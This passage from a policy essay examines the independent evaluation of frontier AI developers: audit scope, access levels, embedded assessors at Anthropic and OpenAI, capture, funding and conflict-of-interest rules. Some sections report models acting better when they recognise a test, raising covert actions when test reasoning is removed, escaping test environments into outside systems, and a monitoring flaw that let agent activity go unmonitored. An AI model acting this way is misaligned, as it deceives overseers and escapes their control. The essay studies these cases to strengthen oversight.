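The scope of the audit is a greater limitation. Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on its safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the risks of internal use, but the developer decides what level of danger it will accept. Auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls, so they may find serious weaknesses there. They do not have to judge whether its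 models are safe, and a developer that sets itself undemanding rules could pass easily by following them.

The act's definition of a frontier model could also miss some systems it is meant to cover. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, whereas Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by what models can do. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

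### Proposals to license evaluators

Illinois is the only US state with an audit requirement, but others are considering one. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" hired by large developers. A new Virginia law requires state officials to study whether such a system would work. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also proposed that national bodies such as the AI safety institutes accredit evaluators.

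A licence would help buyers and regulators identify competent evaluators, and the threat of losing it would discourage the worst conduct. It would do less to reduce the pressure to please clients. Gujarat's pollution auditors could also lose their certification, but that did not keep them honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

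## How much access do evaluators need, and does working inside a company compromise them?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. A few days with a model through an API may be enough to show that it can help with a cyberattack. Showing that it can't help takes much more. Judging whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent usually means working inside the company. Experience with bank supervisors suggests that working this closely with a company can make evaluators too lenient, but also that keeping supervisors at a distance has drawbacks.

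### Kinds and levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They describe three depths of access to the model:

- **Black-box:** evaluators send requests and read the responses, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
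- **Grey-box:** evaluators also see some of the model's internal data, such as how probable it considered each possible next word.
- **White-box:** evaluators can examine all the model's internal calculations and train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

The information given to evaluators can include the training data, the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards. The imaginary Calder Institute, which missed a dangerous later checkpoint, had black-box access and very little information. The time evaluators get to test a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun those that gave surprising results.

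Evaluators may also need access to staff. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list interviews, meetings and messaging channels among the ways to gather evidence.

Good information can sometimes replace access to a model. OpenAI wanted to know whether criminals could fine-tune gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders had the equipment to run the large experiments needed to test this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside reviewers instead spent several weeks examining the company's methods and results, and that their comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

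The paper on access combines model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the evaluation |

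The access levels matter most when an evaluator finds nothing wrong. At AL1, a clean result rules out only the dangers that skilled prompting would reveal in the time available. At AL2, evaluators can measure rare responses more precisely and aim their tests at known weaknesses, so they can rule out more dangers. At AL3, they can also use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities and look for signs that the model was pretending, but a clean result still cannot prove that the model is safe.

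The European code of practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. Until regulators adopt this interpretation or a similar one, a developer could give evaluators AL1 access to a much more capable model and still call it appropriate.

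### Models that recognise a test

Black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect tests and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, adding such reasoning cut the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run either experiment, because it cannot edit a model's reasoning.

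Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the internal calculations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unwritten signs of such recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written suspicions.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but its argument is sound. A fixed list of tools would soon go out of date, whereas this rule would give outsiders new methods as the developer's staff began to use them.

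### What tests of the finished model miss

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so no test of a finished model before its release could have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise at this stage. For example, a model could secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers or sabotage the training of its successor. Other companies have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Charnock and colleagues report three at Anthropic, in which models got out of badly configured test environments and into other organisations' systems, and one at Meta.

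The danger also depends on the company's controls. During its three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have built a copy of the monitoring system for a remote evaluator, but would have had to keep it updated, and the evaluator could not easily have checked that it matched the original.

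Being on site does not guarantee good access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could question staff about the data, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved inadequate. But they could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

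Evaluators still need to test the finished model, because most criminals will have to use the released version with its safeguards. Testing how a company controls its models before release is a separate task.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. A year later, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices. They use company equipment and have access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

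OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of its four assessors have described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
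| Place of work | Anthropic's offices, on its equipment | Inside OpenAI | OpenAI's offices, on its devices |
| Subject | Safety practices, incidents, models and their training | Whether models try to subvert human control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

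The most important difference is in the last row. Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with its own staff, so by default METR can see whatever those staff use for the same work. OpenAI lists what each assessor can see, so an assessor that discovers an unexpected problem may have to ask for more access.

OpenAI also controls other parts of the work:

| Question | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
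| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI agrees a subject with each assessor. |
| Who grants extra access? | Transluce can ask for more at any time, and OpenAI decides. |
| Who approves the evaluator's staff? | OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
| Which employees may assessors interview? | Apollo can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches it, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. |
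| Can assessors read internal messages? | No assessor has access to OpenAI's Slack, according to critics of the programme. |
| Who hears disputes? | Transluce goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |

OpenAI had published its priorities before it signed these agreements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company named four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work. A developer can reasonably suggest where to look, since it knows its systems best. But if the scope also requires its approval, it can keep evaluators away from a subject without refusing a request.

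METR also works at OpenAI, under narrower terms than at Anthropic. The first project covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to the company's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but would probably not see a problem that arose only in another run.

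The rule on interviews may do the most harm. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. OpenAI employees who aren't on Apollo's list cannot do this privately, and those with the most to report may be especially reluctant to let the company know they are talking to evaluators.

Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, not only to the managers it disagrees with, and can approach the committee directly if the normal route fails. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody outside the organisation settles the dispute.

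### OpenAI's September pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that few employees could imagine doing their jobs without Slack and with only an approved list of colleagues to talk to.

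OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about Altman's pledge. The best evidence comes from Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI but wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it might start cautiously but does not show that it has kept the pledge. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is much less specific.

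Even so, the pilots should uncover things that API tests would miss. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it expects broader and deeper access for a second assessment in early 2027. That assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI's restrictions are temporary.

### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to get around them. Access to the model's word probabilities can reveal its size and design. A malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that refuses nothing. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

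Some of these risks are smaller on site. Remote evaluators often need passwords or access keys that work over the internet, and a stolen key may work for months. On-site evaluators can use the company's computers in a secure room. European Central Bank inspectors work this way, with a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also discuss technical safeguards for remote work, some of which would let evaluators study a model's internals without being able to copy the model. But methods such as secure enclaves, which process data in a sealed part of a computer, are still cumbersome.

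Access levels let a developer accept the greater risks of deeper access only when an evaluation needs it. A minor update might get AL1, with the evaluator working remotely. A much more capable model might justify AL3, but with the evaluator working on site, using temporary accounts that record every file they open. The level should depend on what the evaluator is trying to find out as well as on the model. Someone checking how a company responds to alarms needs access to its incident records and staff, but may not need to fine-tune anything.

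Security measures can also weaken an evaluator's independence. If a company can monitor everything evaluators do on its laptops, it may learn which problems they suspect and what questions they plan to ask. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need privacy too, for instance to keep their test questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions could train its next model to pass. The company's security staff could keep the activity records and show them to the teams under evaluation only if the security staff suspect a leak.

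Security also cannot justify every restriction. It is a reason to keep evaluators from taking training code out of the building, but a weak reason to keep employees from discussing that code with them in a secure room. A company should have to explain which secret a restriction protects and why a milder measure would not work.

### Whether closeness leads to capture

Capture occurs when people who are supposed to check an organisation begin to serve its interests. This could happen to embedded evaluators if they come to like the company's staff and share their assumptions, or if they avoid awkward questions because the company can end their access. Gyges argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic and has too few staff to check it. Some METR employees have friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff, so moving into Anthropic's offices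 added to existing ties.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, whose record gives some support to the fear of capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that a number of staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks. One said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Staff also described pressure within the New York Fed itself to reach consensus, which softened findings.

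Another failure occurred at Wells Fargo, where employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had examiners stationed there. In 2017 it published a review of its own work, which found that examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives. The examiners had the information they needed, but the review found no evidence that they had made the bank investigate the cause.

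These cases do not show that examiners based elsewhere would have done better. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, comes closer to a fair comparison. After the OCC closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt than similar banks and became more likely to fail. Supervisors in a regional office have much less contact with a bank than examiners who work inside it, so the study doesn't settle the question for embedded evaluators. But it suggests that what supervisors learn by being nearby can matter more than any leniency that results.

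Embedded AI evaluators are more vulnerable than bank examiners because the company can remove them. But bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, while METR publishes reports that outsiders can criticise.

So far, METR has been willing to contradict its host. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR publicly questioned whether the company's models had already crossed a safety threshold. This is evidence against immediate capture, but it is weak evidence of how METR will behave after two years inside the company, or in a dispute where it could lose its access.

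### Ways to reduce the risk

**Rotation.** An evaluation organisation could stay at a company continuously but replace its staff every year or so. Staggering their departures would let experienced staff teach newcomers how the company's systems work. Rotation would not be enough by itself, because Gujarat made audit firms rotate and they still falsified reports while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

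A fixed-term contract could guarantee access for, say, 18 months and let the developer end it early only for a serious breach, such as a leak. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without immediately losing access. But it would have more reason to please the developer as the contract neared its end. To reduce this pressure, an outside body could decide on renewals, or the contract could rule out renewal so that a different evaluator takes over.

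Short contracts make evaluators less likely to become friendly with a company's staff, but they also leave little time to understand its systems. Transluce's staff will have only six weeks with OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly. This is better for checking a company's monitoring, as long as the evaluators rotate and the company cannot easily dismiss them.

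A statute could give accredited evaluators a right to enter companies, see relevant records and interview employees privately. Illinois's audit law does not require companies to let auditors work on site. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. A legal right would protect evaluators from the threat of dismissal more reliably than any voluntary contract, but lawmakers would need to write it broadly enough to cover new kinds of evidence.

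Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every embedded evaluator should publish a log like this. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. A log can usually describe a request without revealing a secret, for example by stating that the developer withheld records of alarms from one training run.

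A log will not include questions that evaluators were too cautious to ask. To find those, the evaluation organisation could ask a colleague who has never worked at the developer to review the plan and the draft report. That colleague would know less about the developer's systems but would have no friendships there to protect, and could ask, for example, why nobody had requested incident records or spoken to an engineer who resigned.

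## Who should pay evaluators, and which ties should disqualify them?

Developers should pay for evaluations of their models, but someone else should choose the evaluator and deliver the payment. None of the best-known evaluators works that way yet. They are funded by donations, government budgets or fees from the companies they evaluate. Evaluators can also have ties that payment rules don't address, such as owning shares in a developer, hoping to work there or being married to someone who does. These ties need different remedies.

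### How evaluators get their money

METR takes no fee for assessing risks, and no money from developers or their employees. METR (2026) opened its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a "note on independence", where it stated that its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid. METR's listed donors include the UK AI Security Institute, the Pew and Packard foundations, and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

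METR does accept tokens, the units of text by which developers price the use of their models. Gyges argues that this undermines METR's claim to financial independence, because tokens are the developers' main product and METR's supply would sell for many millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so a developer could not close it down by withdrawing them, but doing so would slow or stop much of its research.

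MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a similar policy at AVERI, the auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and Brundage said it took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind.

Transluce is also a nonprofit but has looser rules. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it take money from developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, as long as it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and by 3 November 2026 it had not done a paid evaluation.

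The donors attached no conditions, and some may have wanted a tougher check on their own employer. But few organisations could lose a third of their revenue without laying people off, and donors who work at Anthropic may well own shares in it. The policy also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who resigned in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not appear in the figures.

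Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate for its work, arguing that evaluators need fair pay if their field is to grow into a proper industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Accenture, which works with Anthropic, earns its income from consulting for thousands of clients, so no single evaluation is likely to matter much to it financially. That gives it some protection from pressure by the developer, unless it also does a lot of other business with that developer.

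*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the study of 75 system cards, also found that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate them. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that fund multiple evaluators, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study could count only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may pay for more of this work than it shows.

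Donors don't pick evaluators at random, so their funding should overlap more than chance would predict. The overlap matters in practice because one foundation's change of mind could weaken several evaluators at once. Shared funding also makes a second opinion less valuable. A developer that embeds two nonprofits to get different points of view gains less if the same few foundations support both.

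### Five ways to pay for an evaluation

An evaluator's funding is safest when nobody can withdraw it because they dislike a finding. No arrangement achieves this completely, but some give the power to withdraw funding to more suitable parties than others.

| Who pays | Who could punish an unwelcome finding | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a direct fee | The developer | Hire someone else next time |
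| Donors | The donor | Decline to renew a grant |
| All developers, through a pooled levy | The body that assigns evaluators | Give the evaluator less work or none |
| The government | Ministers or legislators | Cut the budget, replace the head or change the mission |
| An insurer | The insurer | Stop accepting the evaluator's reports |

**Direct fees**, which the developer pays to its evaluator, are the simplest arrangement, and Illinois has chosen them for its yearly audits. They put the cost on the company that creates the risk. But AI evaluators have so few potential clients that the temptation to please each one is especially strong. If six developers hired the same evaluator and paid it equally, each would supply a sixth of its fees, whereas a large accountancy firm can lose a client with little effect on its income.

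**Philanthropy** prevents developers from punishing an evaluator by cutting its funding, but it gives donors that power, and they need not explain why a grant ended. Donors who own shares in AI companies could lose money from a damaging report. Donors who give because they fear AI might instead lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding low risk. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risks it reviewed were low, so pressure from fearful donors has not prevented such findings.

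**Government** funding means evaluators don't depend on developers or donors for money. A government is also the only payer that can legislate to give its evaluators access. However, its evaluators may face political pressure. A minister who wants a national company to get ahead of its rivals may not welcome a report that delays it, and a developer that cannot dismiss a government evaluator can still lobby the people who set the evaluator's budget.

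**Insurers** are the only payers in the table who lose money when an evaluator is too lenient, because they pay for the resulting accidents. This works well for ordinary losses but badly for catastrophes, since insurers cap what they will pay. An insurer whose policy covers losses up to $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to find out which of the two a model might cause. It may also treat the findings as a commercial secret.

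Under all five arrangements, a developer that controls access to the model can punish an evaluator by restricting that access. Better funding therefore fully protects an evaluator only if the evaluator also has a right to the evidence.

### The proposal for a pooled fund

The most developed plan for a levy is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in Tech Policy Press. It is modeled on the TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

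Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that capital spending at the top companies ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what the large companies in the S&P 500 pay on average for financial audits.

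An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, such as good security and a track record in red-teaming, and approve evaluation methods. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

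The plan's greatest strength is that it removes the direct commercial tie between an evaluator and the company it judges. It also resembles the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. But the article's version has several weaknesses.

Companies would join the fund voluntarily, so a company that disliked a report could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Whoever founds the fund will probably have a say in who sits on its board and which assessors qualify. An independent board could come to depend on its contributors much as an evaluator depends on a client, but the pressure would be harder for outsiders to see.

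Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. A company that builds its own data centres has far more capital spending than one that rents the same computing power, though their models may be equally dangerous. A levy on total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

Finally, the fund would choose assessors at its own discretion, so it could reward agreeable ones with more work. An assessor might then soften a finding to please the fund's staff instead of the developer.

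Each of these faults has a remedy. A law could make the levy compulsory and set the rate, so that no company could withhold money over a particular report. The fund could list the qualified evaluators for each subject and choose among them by lottery. The list might hold only two or three names in a field such as biological risk, but a lottery would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient. The fund could set aside money to have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could also buy tokens at the normal price, so that evaluators wouldn't have to accept them as a gift from the developer.

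A compulsory levy of this kind is the best of the five arrangements for most evaluations. Government institutes should still do the work that needs classified information, and philanthropists can keep paying for research that no developer or regulator has asked for. Until a legislature imposes such a levy, direct fees for a fixed term of several years would be better than fees for each report.

### Shares, other business and takeover offers

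An evaluator who owns part of the developer has a conflict of interest even if their fee does not depend on the developer. For example, when Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug in the VIGOR trial, the family of the data monitoring committee's chair owned Merck shares. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on the older drug, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004. The shares may not have affected the committee's decisions, but even an honest chair could not prove that, which is a good reason for the FDA's advice to keep people with a significant financial interest off such committees.

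AI evaluators have similar rules, but the rules vary in scope. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. Transluce excludes people with significant interests and counts shares held by a spouse or dependant, which would cover a case like VIGOR.

Former employees of AI companies are among the people best able to evaluate those companies, but Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell their equity until some time has passed. Requiring them to sell or leave the field would exclude people who cannot yet sell. It is enough to bar them from evaluating their old employer's models until they have sold.

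Other business that depends on a developer can tie an evaluator to it more strongly than the evaluation fee does. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud when raising them could have lost it the client. A consultancy that earns far more from helping clients adopt a developer's models than from evaluating those models would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business, even if it did the evaluation for free.

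An evaluator can have several business ties to the lab it assesses. OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor, and it also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

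The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, its owners now have an idea of what OpenAI might pay, and a harsh report could discourage a second offer. The rules should bar an evaluator only while it is negotiating a sale. If an offer alone disqualified it, a developer could get rid of a critic by making one. The evaluator should also have to promise not to sell itself to any developer it evaluates until, say, two years after its last report.

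Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). AEF-1, the Forum's standard, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But the standard bars financial or organisational control only by the developer under evaluation. This is a weakness, because a rival could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, although it would gain from a damning report and might learn something useful from the evaluator's work. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Goodfire need not have done anything wrong.

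### Jobs, marriages and friendships

Critics have scrutinized METR the most, partly because it has the deepest access and partly because it discloses so much about itself. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and that under the same rules METR might have to withdraw altogether because of its friendships and shared offices.

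Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi adds that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

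The reply about timing is a fair answer to the charge that a director's spouse was investigating OpenAI, because Christiano was not a director at the time. A good rule would still have to cover the weeks or months when someone is discussing such an appointment. The reply about funding is true but does not address whether a marriage creates a conflict of interest.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), has a sensible test for cases like these. Staff should write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. The test resembles the one accountants use for independence in appearance. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have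 to imagine what the outsider would think, and people tend to trust their friends and colleagues more than a stranger would. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This would be cheap, and every embedded evaluator should do it.

AEF-1 is less demanding about employment. It asks whether any of the evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time as they carry out the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found three kinds of tie that this question misses:

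- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment of its research. METR could still answer "No".
- A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- An author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had previously been a consultant to OpenAI and a contributor to that model's system card.

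METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites. But disclosure is too weak a remedy when an evaluator may soon be asking the company for a salary. Medical and scientific journals have long asked about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats them as relevant for 48 months.

A cooling-off rule sets a waiting period between working for a developer and judging it. Two years would be reasonable for AI, though any figure is a matter of judgement. By then the evaluator's former team will have released several new models, so the evaluator is less likely to be checking their own work. A shorter period, perhaps one year, should apply to evaluators who want to join a company they have just assessed. Nonprofit salaries are low by industry standards, so the evaluation organisation should pay people while they wait.

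OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff may catch ties that exist when an assessment starts, but a job offer may come weeks later. Developers therefore also have to promise not to recruit evaluators. A company that agreed not to approach its evaluators during the assessment or for a year afterwards would remove the temptation more reliably than any declaration form.

### Shared donors and shared beliefs

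Gyges also traces indirect funding links between Anthropic's investors and METR. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the research centre from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

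Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. Without proof, the chain of funding shows that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small circle, but not that anyone at Anthropic could cut off METR's funding, which is what would matter most after an unwelcome report. Gyges has a stronger objection to Anthropic's comparison of METR with a bank supervisor, since supervisors are not funded by charities whose donors own shares in the bank.

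Many other evaluators have similar links. Bak-Coleman finds that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share donors, board members and former employers. Much of their money comes from the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to use evidence to do as much good as possible and often regard AI as a threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for a charity that funded the oil industry's independent inspectors.

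The comparison is fair about the money but less helpful in predicting which way evaluators will be biased. People who think AI could destroy humanity seem more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide one, while owning shares in a developer gives evaluators a reason to play dangers down. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, describes another incentive to raise alarm, which is that frightening findings get more media attention. Such findings can even suit a developer that wants people to think its model is powerful.

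Leicht also sees a political risk in the same donors funding both evaluators and policy groups that want laws requiring evaluations, because opponents can accuse the groups of trying to create business for their friends. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it. To prevent such disputes, Leicht would separate evaluation from policy advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry.

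That separation would help with lobbying. It might not produce better evaluators, since people who care about a danger often look harder for it, and an ordinary business has more reason to please whoever hires it. A ban on beliefs would also be unenforceable, because almost everybody qualified to judge a frontier model has an opinion about AI. A better remedy is to use a mix of evaluators with different donors and outlooks, and to have each of them write down before testing which results would count as dangerous. Writing this down makes it harder for them to read a borderline result as confirming what they already thought.

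### When to bar, recuse or disclose

How to handle a tie depends mainly on how much someone stands to gain or lose from the finding, and on whether the tie belongs to the whole organisation or to one person. An organisation with a large stake should not do the evaluation at all, because it cannot step aside from its own work. If only one evaluator has the stake, the organisation can keep that person out of the evaluation. Disclosure is enough for weak ties, and it must suffice for ties that nobody can remove.

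| Tie | If the organisation has it | If one evaluator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the finding | Bar | Bar the arrangement |
| Shares in the developer | Bar | Recuse, including for a spouse's shares |
| Other substantial work for the developer | Bar until a year after it ends | Recuse until two years after it ends |
| Talks about a takeover or a job | Bar while they last | Recuse |
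| Past employment at the developer | Not applicable | Recuse for two years, then disclose |
| Marriage to an employee or director | Not applicable | Recuse |
| Friendships and shared offices | Disclose | Disclose, and recuse from judging a friend's work |
| Donations from the developer's staff | Disclose, and bar above a tenth of revenue | Not applicable |
| Free access to models | Disclose its value | Not applicable |
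| A stake held by a rival | Bar if it gives control, otherwise disclose | Not applicable |
| Shared beliefs | Disclose major donors | Disclose public positions |

A director's ties need special care, because directors control other people's pay and promotion. If the director of an evaluation organisation is married to a developer's executive, the organisation should count as having that tie unless someone else makes every decision about evaluating that developer, including the pay and promotion of the staff who work on the evaluation.

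Limiting staff donations to a tenth of an evaluator's revenue is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary. This one would currently stop Transluce from evaluating Anthropic, whose employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, but not from evaluating OpenAI. The Anthropic donations would still matter in an evaluation of OpenAI, because a harsh report on a rival might please those donors. They would gain much less from it than from a favorable report on their own employer, so disclosing the donations is enough.

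The rules would work like this for an invented company, Marlow, which has 20 staff and wants to assess a developer called Northgate with a team of six. Marlow has these ties:

- It has a $1.5 million contract to improve Northgate's safety filters.
- It uses $2 million of free tokens from Northgate a year, compared with a cash budget of $9 million.
- One of Northgate's competitors owns 3% of Marlow and has no seat on its board.
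- The team leader left Northgate ten months ago and has sold all their shares.
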